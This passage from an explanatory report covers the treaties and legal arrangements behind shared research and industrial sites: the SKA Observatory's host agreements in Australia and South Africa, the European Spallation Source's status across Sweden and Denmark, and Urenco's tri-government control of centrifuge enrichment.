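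The British agreement lasts as long as the SKAO uses premises in the country, unless the United Kingdom withdraws or the SKAO dissolves. If the United Kingdom withdraws, the agreement refers to the Convention's withdrawal article, which does not mention buildings. The rules are more detailed if the two sides agree to close a site, and those on leftover equipment and compensation are much the same as in Britain's agreement with the European Space Agency.

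In 2012, the members intended to sign hosting agreements with Australia and South Africa by March 2013. According to *SKAO signs hosting agreements with Australia and South Africa* (van Wyk, 2021), they signed them on 14 October 2021. Both agreements cover the telescopes until the SKAO has dismantled them and restored the land. They require the SKAO's operations to meet or exceed local and national laws on health, safety and the environment.

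The Australian and South African agreements are largely the same, and Australia's also refers to other hosts. A clause reproduced in Ball's *SKAO-Australia Host Country Agreement Monitoring Committee Terms of Reference* (2023) provides for a review at least once a year. The review may consider how the SKAO's future plans affect its agreement with another host. The results go to the Council, where South Africa has a seat, so each telescope host can see whether the other is keeping its promises.

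### Land and Indigenous rights

South Africa's project office negotiated to buy 32 pieces of land covering 118,000 hectares for the core of SKA-Mid, according to Engineering News' *SKA SA, Agri SA partner to benefit Karoo communities*. This is roughly 200 times CERN's total area. For the antennas along three spiral arms extending from the core, the office planned to obtain servitudes, which are rights to use land owned by someone else. This would let the farmers keep most of their land.

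SKA-Low is on a former cattle property, Boolardy Station. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, leases it from the state of Western Australia and gives the SKAO a licence to use part of it. *Inyarrimanha Ilgari Bundara, the CSIRO Murchison Radio-astronomy Observatory, Management Plan* (Wheadon, 2023) lists several other users of the site, including ASKAP.

The Wajarri Yamaji hold native title to the land, a right that Australian law recognizes because of their traditional connection to it. Building an observatory there requires their consent, which they give through an Indigenous land use agreement in return for benefits and compensation. According to a draft published by the Government of Western Australia (2019), they had already consented to a lease for ASKAP and, if Australia won the contest to host it, the SKA. They then negotiated a new agreement for the SKA with CSIRO and the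 federal and state governments, which was registered on 4 November 2022.

The SKAO is not a party to the land use agreement, but its licence must comply with it. CSIRO must keep the total cleared area for all telescopes on the site below 1,000 hectares at any time. Clearing by other users therefore reduces the area SKA-Low can clear, and restoring land increases it. A committee that includes Wajarri representatives meets every three months to discuss how to protect culturally important places and objects.

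To offer this site, the federal government needed a lease from Western Australia and the consent of the Wajarri. It signed the host agreement a year before the new land use agreement was complete, so the host agreement recognized that the land use agreement would come before construction.

### Radio-quiet zones

A mobile phone mast or a badly shielded motor can drown out the signals the telescopes are built to detect. The SKAO's privileges and immunities keep officials out of its premises but give it no power over transmitters outside them, so both host agreements oblige the governments to protect the telescopes from radio interference.

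The Australian zone has several rings and extends 260 kilometres from the observatory. Radio astronomy has priority in the inner ring. The surrounding district has only about 120 inhabitants, and existing cattle stations may continue to operate. The federal communications regulator licenses transmitters. Western Australia controls mining and grants no new rights around the site unless a minister makes an exception.

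Suppose a company wants to open a mine 50 kilometres away and use two-way radios there. It would need a federal licence for the radios and might need a state exception for the mine. CSIRO advises both governments on the interference, but the governments decide. The SKAO could complain that Australia had broken the host agreement, but it could not stop the mine.

SKA-Mid also has a radio-quiet zone established by law, according to SKAO's *South Africa*. The Government Gazette (2010) defined its protected core farm by farm. The site committee thought Australia had better legal protection but expected southern Africa to have less interference overall, largely because of conditions at its distant antenna sites.

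### Operating partners, staff and customs

The SKAO runs each telescope with a national partner, CSIRO for SKA-Low and the South African Radio Astronomy Observatory (SARAO) for SKA-Mid. Acting for the host government, each partner employs local staff and provides an engineering centre for maintenance and a science centre that runs the observations. The SKAO therefore doesn't have to build a large organization in each country, but it depends on the partners for much of its daily work. CSIRO is also the SKAO's landlord and runs its own telescope on the site. To reduce this conflict of interest, CSIRO has a separate team that must treat all users impartially.

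A worker's legal position depends on the employer. An Australian engineer who works for CSIRO pays ordinary taxes and has no special immunity. If CSIRO seconds her to the SKAO, she counts as SKAO staff under the Convention and has immunity for her official acts. Australia can still tax her salary, because the Convention lets each state deny the tax exemption to its own nationals and permanent residents. The United Kingdom does this too, but CERN's hosts must exempt their own nationals' CERN salaries.

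The SKAO pays no duty on valuable goods it imports for official use. Each state can attach conditions, and its quarantine laws still apply. In Australia, earthmoving vehicles must pass an inspection for soil and foreign plants before entering the site. Unlike the European Space Agency, the SKAO has no right under its Convention to move goods freely between its establishments, so a spare part sent from South Africa to Australia has to leave one customs system and enter another.

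### Different frequencies and where the data go

SKA-Low observes between 50 and 350 megahertz (MHz) with small fixed antennas, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's report *Çölün ortasına 131.072 antenden orman inşa ediliyor*. SKA-Mid uses dishes to observe higher frequencies. Hydrogen gas emits radio waves at about 1,420 MHz, but the expansion of the universe stretches them on their way to Earth, which lowers their frequency. Waves from the universe's first billion years arrive at about 200 MHz or less, which, of the two telescopes, only SKA-Low can detect. SKA-Mid can study hydrogen in nearer galaxies, whose waves have stretched less.

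If either telescope closed, the other could continue but could not take over the lost observations. This affects how much leverage each host has.

Each country also has a processing centre, where a supercomputer turns the antenna signals into data astronomers can use. Sözcü puts the expected data flow at about one terabyte per second, or roughly 86,000 terabytes a day. Storing all the raw data or sending it abroad would be hard at that rate, so the SKAO has to process it in the host country first. Losing the processing centre could therefore stop a telescope's scientific work even if every antenna still worked.

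Astronomers will get their data mainly through regional centres that the member states plan to run. France, for example, has set up a laboratory to deal with the computing problems, according to Barradas's *Square Kilometre Array (SKA) project, South Africa/Australia* (2026). The Council decides who may use the telescopes and their data.

The Convention also protects data that belong to the SKAO, wherever they are and whoever holds them. If the SKAO stored its data at an Italian university, for example, the Italian police could not seize them without the SKAO's consent. The protection is less certain for copies that belong to the university.

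### Construction, money and members in 2026

In January 2026, the SKAO combined signals from two SKA-Mid dishes for the first time. Seven dishes then stood on the site and another 12 were on their way from China, according to the Science and Technology Facilities Council's *SKAO’s South African telescope achieves first ‘fringes’ milestone*. The complete telescope will have 197 dishes, including MeerKAT's 64.

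SKA-Low produced its first image in March 2025, using 1,024 antennas in four stations. By the end of that year, engineers had assembled about 15,000 of the planned 131,072 antennas. The SKAO intends to build 307 stations first and expand to 512 later.

Funding could determine how soon the SKAO expands from 307 stations to 512. Since the Council cannot make a member pay more, it can cover a shortage only by asking for voluntary payments, borrowing, attracting new members or building less. The project was scaled back in 2014–15, before the treaty existed. Borrowing would only postpone the problem, because no member has to help repay a loan unless it explicitly agrees to.

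New members have broadened the funding base. The Convention took effect for five states in January 2021, and Portugal and China joined later that year. According to the FCDO's list, Switzerland, Spain, Canada, India, Germany and Sweden followed between 2022 and 2025. France became the 14th member on 4 June 2026.

New Zealand bid with Australia to host the SKA but has not joined the Observatory. In 2012, the members named eight African countries that would host parts of the SKA with South Africa, but none of them has joined either. The Convention names only South Africa and Australia as hosts of the first phase.

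## The European Spallation Source in Lund and Copenhagen

The European Spallation Source (ESS) will produce neutrons in Lund, in southern Sweden, and process its experimental data in Denmark. Eleven states founded it in 2015 under an EU regulation instead of a treaty, and the United Kingdom and Spain joined later. The regulation gives ESS some tax exemptions but no immunity from courts or police, so ESS depends much more on ordinary national law than CERN or the SKA Observatory does.

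### A neutron source and a computing centre

Researchers use beams of neutrons to study the structure of materials, from metals to proteins. ESS's 600-metre accelerator will bring protons to 96% of the speed of light, according to ESS. The protons will hit a rotating tungsten wheel and knock neutrons out of the metal, a process called spallation. A moderator then slows the neutrons to a speed the instruments can use. Spallation involves no chain reaction, so the supply of neutrons stops when the proton beam stops.

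Fragneto (2024), in *European Spallation Source update*, dates the decision to build in Lund to 2009 and the start of construction to 2014. A Swedish company ran the project at first, with Sweden and Denmark as host countries. ESS's *Statutes of the European Spallation Source ERIC* (2021) set out how the two hosts divide the facilities and costs, with all amounts in January 2013 prices:

| | Sweden | Denmark |
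|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Accelerator, target and instruments | Data management and software centre |
| Planned staff in full operation | About 430 | 60 to 65 |
| Contribution to construction | 645 million euros | 230 million euros |
| Share of the 1,843 million euro budget | 35% | 12.5% |

Denmark, with about six million people, promised more than Germany's 202.5 million euros. Only 32 million euros of the budget was for the Danish centre. Most of Denmark's money therefore paid for a facility in Sweden, though Danish researchers can easily reach it across the Øresund strait.

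The Danish centre, DMSC, used to be in central Copenhagen. NORDUnet's *Inauguration of ESS Data Centre Copenhagen* describes the opening of a data centre there with a dedicated link to the server room in Lund. When the lease expired at the end of 2023, ESS moved DMSC to the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) in Lyngby, north of Copenhagen. About 35 specialists worked there by April 2024, according to ESS (2024).

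The staff had opposed the move. In *Open letter to ESS Council*, Ward (2023) wrote on behalf of the centre's union club that Lyngby would be more than two hours from Lund by public transport. The club wanted another office in central Copenhagen, because it expected software engineers to leave and contact with Lund to suffer. The club said ESS did not reply.

ESS's *Computing Centre* lists computing equipment at the Danish premises and at the main site in Lund, including a cluster with 4,092 processor cores. *European Spallation Source update* (Fragneto, 2026) reports that ESS has chosen DTU to host DMSC's servers. If the Danish centre failed, the accelerator could keep running, but researchers would struggle to turn the detectors' signals into results.

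### How the EU creates an ERIC

ESS is a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), a legal form that the Council of the European Union created for shared research facilities in *Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009* (2009). To set one up, the future members send the European Commission draft statutes and a description of the facility. The host state adds a declaration that it recognizes the ERIC as an international body for value added tax (VAT) and excise duties. After consulting independent experts, the Commission accepts or rejects the application. An ERIC becomes a legal person on the day the decision takes effect.

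The Commission adopted its decision on ESS on 19 August 2015. According to ESS's *Governance*, the ERIC was established on 31 August and had fully replaced the Swedish company by 1 October. ESS (2017) explained that this route saves time because national parliaments need not approve a new treaty for each facility. CERN's labour treaties, by comparison, took more than three years to be ratified.

Every EU country must give an ERIC the widest legal capacity that its law gives to any legal entity. ESS can therefore rent offices, sign contracts and go to court in Denmark without a separate treaty. Its non-EU members (Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom) must also recognize its legal personality.

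The EU does not have to join an ERIC or pay its debts, whereas it is a member of joint undertakings such as EuroHPC. But the Commission must approve changes to essential parts of an ERIC's statutes, such as the seat, the tasks and the members' liability. If an ERIC seriously breaks the rules and does not correct the problem, the Commission can force it to wind up by repealing the decision that created it, a power that no outside body has over CERN.

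The tax exemptions cover VAT and excise duty on purchases above 300 euros for ESS's official, non-economic work. Both host states charge 25% VAT, so ESS saves 2,500 euros on a pump that costs 10,000 euros before tax. The exemption also covers equipment that members buy for ESS's exclusive use, which helps because members can make part of their contributions in equipment. ESS can set its own procurement rules. Its staff pay ordinary income tax, while CERN's staff pay an internal tax.

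ESS's creditors are also in a stronger position than CERN's. The consortium that built CERN's LEP tunnel could not get the Swiss courts to hear its case. A builder with a similar claim against ESS could sue and, if it won, ask the authorities to seize ESS's assets. ESS can also become insolvent, in which case Swedish law would generally apply.

### Swedish law, Danish law and the statutes

The statutes list the law that governs ESS's creation and internal functioning in this order:

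1. EU law, especially the ERIC regulation
2. the law of the state where ESS has its seat, which is Sweden, for matters that EU law does not fully regulate
3. the statutes and the rules that implement them.

CERN can write internal rules that displace national law, but ESS's rules have to fit within Swedish law. For example, the ERIC regulation leaves the publication of accounts to the applicable law, so if Swedish law set a deadline, ESS's governing Council could not extend it by six months.

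The regulation's preamble recognizes that an ERIC may also operate in a second state, whose law should apply to specific matters defined in the statutes. ESS's statutes make little use of this option. They never name Danish law, although under their rules it governs the employment contracts of people who usually work in Lyngby.

In 2017, ESS went further and told suppliers that Swedish law would generally apply to it, except at the Danish centre. This fits territoriality better and need not conflict with the statutes, because their list covers only ESS's creation and internal functioning. Danish rules on fire safety, crime and working conditions apply in Lyngby as in any other office, and Danish police with a warrant do not need the Director General's consent to enter. But when the Council votes on the Danish centre's budget, it follows EU law, Swedish law and the statutes.

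Disputes between members, or between a member and ESS, go to the EU's Court of Justice. This applies to the United Kingdom too, although it has left the EU. For disputes with outsiders, such as suppliers, EU rules determine which country's courts have jurisdiction, and Swedish law fills any gaps.

### An employee who works in both countries

Suppose Anna, a software engineer, lives in Copenhagen and works for ESS three days a week in Lund and two in Lyngby.

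The law of the country where Anna habitually works governs her employment contract. That country is most likely Sweden, since she spends three of her five working days in Lund. The test resembles CERN's predominant-share rule, but ESS applies it to each employee, while CERN applies its rule to a whole service contract. If Anna later worked four days a week in Lyngby, Danish law would probably replace Swedish law.

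Social security follows a different test. Under EU Regulation 883/2004, someone who regularly works in two member states belongs to the system of the state where she lives if she does a substantial part of her work there, normally at least 25%. Anna does 40% of her work in Denmark, so she belongs to the Danish system, and ESS must register and pay contributions there. If she worked only one day a week in Lyngby, her Danish share would fall to 20% and she would join the Swedish system, because her only employer has its seat in Sweden.

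That one day could be expensive for ESS, because Swedish employers pay social security contributions of about 31% of salary, while Denmark finances most of its benefits from general taxes.

Anna's income tax depends first on the tax treaty between the Nordic countries. Sweden can tax what she earns for her work in Sweden. Denmark, where she lives, can tax her whole salary but must give relief for the Swedish tax. If she earns 600,000 Danish kroner a year, 360,000 relates to her days in Lund and 240,000 to her days in Lyngby.

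Sweden and Denmark also have a special agreement for commuters across the Øresund. If an employee does at least half of her work in her employer's country, some work in her home country can count as work done there. Anna would have to ask the tax authorities whether regular days at ESS's own office in Lyngby qualify. If they do, Sweden could tax her whole salary.

Her colleague Erik works the same days but lives in Malmö, Sweden. He belongs to the Swedish social security system, and Sweden can tax his whole salary. The Nordic treaty normally prevents Denmark from taxing pay for short working stays if the employer is based elsewhere, but not if a permanent establishment in Denmark bears the salary. Erik would need to find out whether the Danish centre counts as one.

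Anna could therefore have a Swedish contract, Danish social security and tax bills in both countries, while Erik might deal only with Sweden.

### Sweden's role in nuclear safety

Although ESS has no reactor, it needs licences from the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) because its proton beam will make the target and nearby equipment radioactive. Fragneto's 2026 slides mark an SSM review and an "INP" (presumably initial neutron production) licence as complete.

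Unlike CERN, which works under its own certified safety rules, ESS has accepted a national licence. It needs only one national radiation regulator because the accelerator, target and instruments are all in Sweden. Licensing can affect the schedule, but it has not been the main cause of delay. In an October 2023 project update, ESS (2023) attributed a seven-day delay to safety documents and licensing, and a 13-day delay to a helium circulator.

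### Debts, dismantling and withdrawal

ESS is liable for its own debts. Each member's liability for these debts is limited to its annual contribution under the agreed budget, even if ESS becomes insolvent. ESS must also insure itself against the risks of building and running the facility.

Dismantling is an exception, and it could be expensive for Sweden. The members share the cost only up to the equivalent of three years' operating costs, and the "host state of the Organisation" pays the rest. That term almost certainly excludes Denmark, because it is singular and both the seat and the radioactive equipment are in Sweden.

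The estimates in the statutes are 177 million euros for dismantling and 140 million a year for normal operating costs, which would put the limit at 420 million. If dismantling cost 500 million, Sweden would pay the last 80 million alone, in addition to its share of the rest. The plan is to close ESS in 2065, so any estimate is very uncertain.

A member can leave at the end of a year if it gives three years' notice, but not before 31 December 2026. Notice given in October 2026 would take effect at the end of 2029. Before then, the Council must decide what the member owes for construction, operation, dismantling and any losses it causes.

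If Denmark left ESS, the organization could legally stay in Lyngby, because an ERIC has legal capacity in every EU country, including non-members. Sweden's departure would be much more difficult, because an ERIC must have its seat in a member's territory. ESS would have to move its seat out of Sweden, with the approval of the Council and the Commission, even though its accelerator would still be in Lund.

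### Cost and schedule to late 2026

The statutes limit construction costs to 1,843 million euros in 2013 prices. The 13 members' commitments add up to about 1,778 million, which leaves at least 65 million without a contributor. Raising the limit or changing contributions requires a unanimous Council vote, so even Estonia, which promised 4.6 million, can block an increase.

The annual budget needs 67% of the votes at the meeting, and no more than half the members may vote against it. During construction, members' votes are weighted by their contributions. Sweden has about 36% of the votes, so it can block the budget alone. The Council will review the distribution of votes when operation begins.

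The original plan was for steady operation to start in 2026, with 22 instruments and a beam power of 5 megawatts. In December 2021, the Council approved a revised plan for 15 instruments and 2 megawatts. ESS said the members were discussing how to pay for a two-year extension covering 2026 and 2027.

The schedule has continued to slip. In October 2023, ESS expected the first protons on the target in May 2025. The expected date later moved to February 2026 and then, according to ESS's *Working around the clock at the Neutron Factory*, to March 2026. In November 2025, a brief power disruption damaged the moderator, and ESS said it might have to install a replacement towards the end of 2026.

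Fragneto's slides, based on the project's status in February 2026, put delivery of the replacement at 15 October 2026 and the first beam on target at 27 January 2027. Users would start at the beginning of 2028 with seven to ten instruments. According to ESS's *On the Road to Science*, the new moderator should also supply the instruments with more neutrons. Meanwhile, ESS has continued to test the accelerator by sending the beam into a block that absorbs it. These tests included a first pulse of 1.5 milliseconds on 3 July 2026.

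## Urenco and three governments' control of one enrichment technology

Urenco enriches uranium for nuclear power stations at plants in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It is a commercial company without the privileges and immunities of an international organization, and each plant needs a licence from its host state. But under a 1970 treaty, the Dutch, British and German governments jointly decide where Urenco may build, what it may export and who may see its technology.

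### Why centrifuges are sensitive

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two kinds of atom with different weights. Only the lighter kind, uranium-235, splits easily, and it makes up about 0.7% of the metal. Enrichment raises that share. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while nuclear weapons usually need about 90%.

A gas centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous uranium compound, at very high speed. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, so the gas nearer the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant passes it through many centrifuges in series. If operators connect the machines differently, or feed the product back in, the same centrifuges can enrich uranium to weapons grade.

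The industry measures enrichment work in tonnes of separative work. According to Bannink, of the Laka Foundation, a documentation centre in the Dutch anti-nuclear movement, a plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes a year can supply about eight large reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one weapon. Producing that from natural uranium takes roughly 5.4 tonnes of separative work if the product is 90% uranium-235 and the waste contains 0.3%. A plant that can supply only one large reactor, with a capacity of 125 tonnes a year, could therefore make material for about 23 weapons a year.

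Centrifuge plants are also easier to hide than plants that use the older method, gaseous diffusion, because they need far less electricity. Inspectors can check a plant they know about, but a country with the drawings could build a second one in secret.

### The Treaty of Almelo

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing centrifuges in the 1960s, when Western Europe bought most of its enriched uranium from the United States. They signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it entered into force on 19 July 1971. The UK Treaty Series published the text as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971).

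The treaty leaves business to jointly owned companies, in which each state or a firm it chooses may hold an equal share. A Joint Committee, with one representative from each government, supervises these companies. All its decisions must be unanimous. It decides on:

- the transfer or licensing of the technology outside the three countries
- exports of equipment and materials, including enriched uranium, to other countries
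- the sites of major installations
- questions about secret information and security
- changes in the companies' ownership.

The committee can also issue directives that the companies must carry out.

None of the three states may use centrifuges to enrich uranium commercially outside the collaboration. They must first offer any new commercial research programme to the joint companies, and may go ahead alone only if the companies don't accept it within four months. The companies must try to meet every order from customers in the three countries. If money is short, they must still meet an order when the customer's country provides the missing finance. This helps a country with many reactors get the companies to expand.

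The states must ensure that their collaboration does not help any state without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and the Netherlands, to get them. The joint companies may not produce weapons-grade uranium for weapons. Bannink notes that Britain, which already had nuclear weapons, could still enrich Urenco's uranium further for military use. The British government said it would do this only with uranium from its own plant.

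Since 1981, any of the three governments has been able to leave the Almelo treaty with one year's notice. The duties on secrecy, inspections and peaceful use continue until the parties agree on replacements. By contrast, if the Franco-Swiss convention on CERN ended, its special rules for the site would lapse. Bannink reports a common view that one state's departure would end the Almelo treaty altogether, so threatening to leave became a way to force decisions. The text requires only talks on the consequences of a departure.

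### The plants and their owners

The sizes in this table are Bannink's figures, mostly for 2018:

| Plant | First centrifuge plant | Separative work per year |
|---|---|---|
| Almelo, Netherlands | Pilot plant in 1970, commercial plant in 1977 | 5,200 tonnes |
| Capenhurst, United Kingdom | Pilot plant in 1972, commercial plant in 1976 | 4,600 tonnes |
| Gronau, Germany | 1985 | Licence for 4,500 tonnes |
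| Eunice, United States | 2010 | 4,900 tonnes |

West Germany's pilot plant opened in October 1972 at Almelo, in the Netherlands, rather than in West Germany. Bannink mentions two possible reasons: the Allies' postwar limits on German nuclear work, and the negotiations over West Germany's entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. According to the works he cites, the NPT talks were the main reason.

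The United States also preferred not to have enrichment plants on German soil, according to *Almelo en de non-proliferatie*, a study for a Dutch peace institute (van Ginkel, Neuman and Visser, 1977). The study adds that the partners agreed to build Germany's share at Almelo until the site had a capacity of at least 600 tonnes. West Germany therefore had its own centrifuges in a country where it could not license or police them.

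Until August 1993, each plant belonged more or less to one country, and Urenco was their joint sales organization. A reorganization that month made Urenco the owner of all the plants. The Dutch state and the British government each own a third of the company, and two German energy companies, RWE and E.ON, share the last third equally. The German government has a vote in the Joint Committee but no shares.

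### The dispute over fuel for Brazil

In June 1975, West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with eight reactors and with plants for enriching uranium and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Plutonium can be used in new fuel or in weapons, and Brazil had not signed the NPT. Brazil, West Germany and the IAEA signed an agreement in February 1976 that allowed inspections and banned any use in nuclear explosives. Urenco was to supply enriched uranium for two of the reactors, Angra 2 and 3, from 1981.

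Van Ginkel and colleagues urged the Dutch government to get enrichment and reprocessing removed from the German deal. If that failed, they wanted it to refuse to supply the fuel unless Brazil gave stronger guarantees, including at least storage of the plutonium under IAEA control.

In December 1977, the Dutch government accepted weaker terms, according to the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* of 7 February 1978. Brazil would store its plutonium under IAEA rules if such rules existed by 1985, when the first fuel would be due for reprocessing. If not, Brazil and the three governments would work out their own arrangement.

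The Dutch parliament rejected this compromise. It approved an expansion of the Almelo plant but demanded that Brazil agree to firmer rules on plutonium by 1981. It also wanted every new Urenco customer to accept inspections of all its nuclear activities.

Exports needed a unanimous decision whichever plant enriched the uranium, so the Dutch had the legal power to block fuel from Capenhurst as well as from Almelo. Britain had the same power. When a member of parliament asked Tony Benn, the British energy secretary, whether he would veto the export, Benn answered, "There is no need for a veto," according to Hansard (1978), the British parliamentary record. He considered the negotiated conditions adequate.

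However, the CIA called Dutch leverage "slight", because the partners were willing to supply Brazil whatever the Dutch decided. Britain could do the enrichment at Capenhurst. West Germany had no enrichment plant at home, so without the Dutch it would have needed British capacity or a new plant. On a plain reading, the treaty barred exports without Dutch consent, so the partners' real threat was probably to give up the collaboration.

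The Netherlands also had money at stake. The CIA thought Britain and West Germany could have claimed enormous damages if the Dutch had blocked the Almelo expansion. According to van Ginkel and colleagues, German customers accounted for about 60% of Urenco's contracts and British customers for 30%. If its partners had left, the Netherlands would have lost most of this business and its influence over their exports.

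Opposition at home was strong, and between 45,000 and 50,000 people demonstrated in Almelo on 4 March 1978. But the lower house eventually approved the supply to Brazil by a narrow majority, according to the chronology Kernenergie in Nederland. The parties in favour held 81 of the 150 seats. Some Christian Democrats who had criticized the contract for months voted for it because the cabinet might otherwise have fallen.

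### What the letters of September 1978 settled

The Netherlands and Brazil exchanged letters on 1 September 1978, which the Dutch treaty series published as Tractatenblad's *Briefwisseling inzake de levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië* (1978). They agreed that:

- the 1976 agreement, including its ban on explosives, would apply to uranium enriched in the Netherlands and to any nuclear material produced from it
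- Brazil would need West Germany's consent to send this material to another country
- Brazil and West Germany would agree on how to protect it physically
- any plutonium that Brazil extracted from Urenco's fuel would go into an IAEA storage system or, until one existed, a temporary system agreed by the four governments.

The Dutch ambassador added that if the IAEA had no system two years before Brazil was due to start reprocessing, the four governments would work together on a temporary one. They understood that either the IAEA's system or the temporary one would be ready before reprocessing began.

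Three days later, the Netherlands and West Germany exchanged their own letters, which appeared in the Tractatenblad under the same title. Brazil dealt only with Bonn, but West Germany had to get Dutch agreement before it let Brazil re-export uranium enriched in the Netherlands. This Dutch veto did not cover uranium from Capenhurst.

The Dutch parliament's pressure seems to have changed fairly little. In June, the Foreign Office minister Frank Judd told the British parliament that Brazil had accepted the storage plan in January (Hansard, *Brazil uranium supplies*). The September letters contain the same plan, without a 1981 deadline. The ambassador's statement clarified the timing but still depended on four governments agreeing later.

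The storage plan was never tested, because the IAEA's members did not agree on a system and Brazil did not reprocess the fuel from its Angra reactors. Urenco was also slow to start deliveries. By February 1980, it had supplied only its three home countries, according to Hansard (1980).

### Did the dispute lead to the plant at Gronau?

The CIA reported that the Dutch decision to expand Almelo disappointed some German businessmen, who wanted to use the dispute as an excuse to push the Dutch out of Urenco and build at Gronau, about 40 kilometres away. Urenco's German partner applied for the first permit there in March 1978. In May, the British government said that talks on the conditions for Brazil were still going on, according to Hansard (1978).

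But the plan for a German plant was older. Bannink writes that the Joint Committee had secretly agreed in 1974 and 1977 to allow one once Urenco's total capacity reached 2,000 tonnes. If he is right, the Netherlands had already given away much of its veto over the site. Members of the Dutch parliament apparently did not know this, since they supported the expansion at Almelo because they assumed it would prevent a German plant.

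The dispute probably strengthened an existing German wish for a plant at home, but the documents do not prove that it caused or hastened the decision. The Joint Committee's papers are secret, and the treaties and parliamentary records show no formal Dutch veto. The CIA forecast that Britain and West Germany would supply Brazil without the Dutch, but the Dutch vote meant that they never had to decide whether to do so.

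### How the treaty model spread

Urenco could not open a plant in the United States under the Almelo treaty alone, because American officials and staff would need secret information. The three governments and the United States signed an agreement in Washington on 24 July 1992. Its German text appears in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Vereinbarung über die Errichtung, den Bau und den Betrieb einer Urananreicherungsanlage* (1994). The agreement entered into force in 1995 and, according to Bannink, applies the conditions of the Almelo treaty to the United States. The United States therefore hosts an enrichment plant whose product its government cannot use for weapons.

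The Dutch government told parliament that secret information from the American plant can return to Urenco in Europe only through a special procedure. Urenco needed this information to run the plant properly.

The agreement did not guarantee Urenco a site. It first chose Homer, Louisiana, where residents argued that it had picked one of the poorest places on its list and the one with the highest share of African Americans. The project failed to get a licence. Urenco also failed in Tennessee, then received a licence for Eunice, New Mexico, in 2006 and began enriching uranium there in 2010.

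France joined in a different way, through its nuclear company Areva (now Orano), which wanted centrifuges to replace an old diffusion plant. Areva and Urenco became equal owners of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and makes the machines for both, but they remained competitors in selling enrichment. The four governments signed a treaty in Cardiff on 12 July 2005, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007).

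The Cardiff treaty created a second committee, with four members and the same unanimity rule. It covers technology transfers and the sites of ETC's factories, but not exports of enriched uranium. France can therefore block the sale of centrifuge drawings to another country, but it has no say over Urenco's fuel contracts. Owning shares in ETC does not by itself give access to secret information. Bannink describes the centrifuges as "black boxes" for the companies that run them.

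On 24 January 2011, the four governments and the United States signed a further agreement in Paris. It allows new American plants other than the one at Eunice to use ETC's technology. Areva wanted to build such a plant in Idaho but later dropped the project.

### The Khan leak

By the time of the Brazil dispute, Urenco's technology had reached Pakistan. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in 1972 for an Amsterdam firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974, he helped translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge, the G-2. Almelo was adopting German designs because, according to Bannink, an evaluation committee had rejected the Dutch centrifuge in 1973. Khan returned to Pakistan in December 1975 and later led the programme that enriched uranium for its bombs. His network went on to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

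A Dutch government inquiry could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken secrets or passed them on. But the inquiry considered it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive information through him, according to Kernenergie in Nederland. In 1983, a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage. An appeal court overturned the verdict because the summons had not been properly served.

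The three governments' vetoes could not have stopped Khan, because the Joint Committee decides only on transfers proposed to it, and he proposed none. Under the common secrecy rules, each state was responsible for checking the people and firms on its own territory. West Germany therefore depended on Dutch vetting of Khan, a subcontractor's employee, to protect German drawings. By pooling their designs, the partners had increased the number of workplaces from which a design could leak.

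The Cardiff treaty requires national agencies to report a loss or suspected leak to each other promptly and to investigate it. This might help governments react sooner, but they cannot take back a design that someone has already copied.

### Eurodif, with several owners and one host

France chose a different arrangement for Eurodif, the enrichment company it founded in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Eurodif built a single diffusion plant at Tricastin, in southern France. The other shareholders paid for part of the plant and could buy part of its output, but France kept the technology to itself. This protected the secrets better than Urenco's arrangement did, but it left the partners dependent on France for deliveries.

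Sweden soon withdrew, and Iran took over its stake in 1975. Iran owned 40% of a Franco-Iranian company that held 25% of Eurodif, which gave it an indirect share of 10%. Iran also lent about a billion dollars for the plant.

After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new government cancelled most of the country's nuclear programme and stopped its payments. It then asked for the loan back and later for enriched uranium, which France refused to deliver. The two countries did not settle the dispute over the money until 1991. Iran kept its shares but received no uranium. Iranian officials have since used the case to argue that their country needs its own enrichment plants.

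Iran's position was weak partly because it had broken its own commitments first, but also because it had no veto over the plant's other customers and no second plant to turn to. Britain had both a veto and a second plant in 1978. Eurodif closed its diffusion plant in 2012, and the plant that replaced it at Tricastin uses ETC's centrifuges.

### Ownership, expansion and German policy

The Dutch government announced in 2013 that it wanted to sell its shares in Urenco, partly because Britain was planning to sell too. By late 2016, the plans had stalled. The owners wanted lasting security commitments from buyers but could not agree on how to guarantee them. Ronnes (2018) asked the Dutch government, in the parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Ronnes c.s*, not to cooperate in a sale under any conditions. In 2025, the same owners still held the three equal shares.

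Demand for Urenco's services has risen since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because many Western power companies want to stop buying Russian fuel. Urenco started the first group of new centrifuges at Eunice in May 2025, as part of a 700-tonne expansion that it plans to complete in 2027. It is also adding 750 tonnes at Almelo and expects the first of these machines to start in 2027. At Capenhurst, it is using British government money to prepare a plant that will produce more highly enriched fuel for new types of reactor.

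Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in April 2023, but its phase-out law does not cover Gronau. In March 2019 the Bundestag rejected a bill by the Greens and the Left Party to include the plant, but the government could still propose such a law. The Joint Committee must approve the site of a new plant, but the treaty gives it no vote on closing an existing one. Britain and the Netherlands could object that Germany had promised to promote the joint plants, and the owners might claim compensation. If Gronau closed, Urenco would lose less than a quarter of its capacity, by Bannink's figures, and could do some of Gronau's work at its other plants.

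## AI computing sites in several countries

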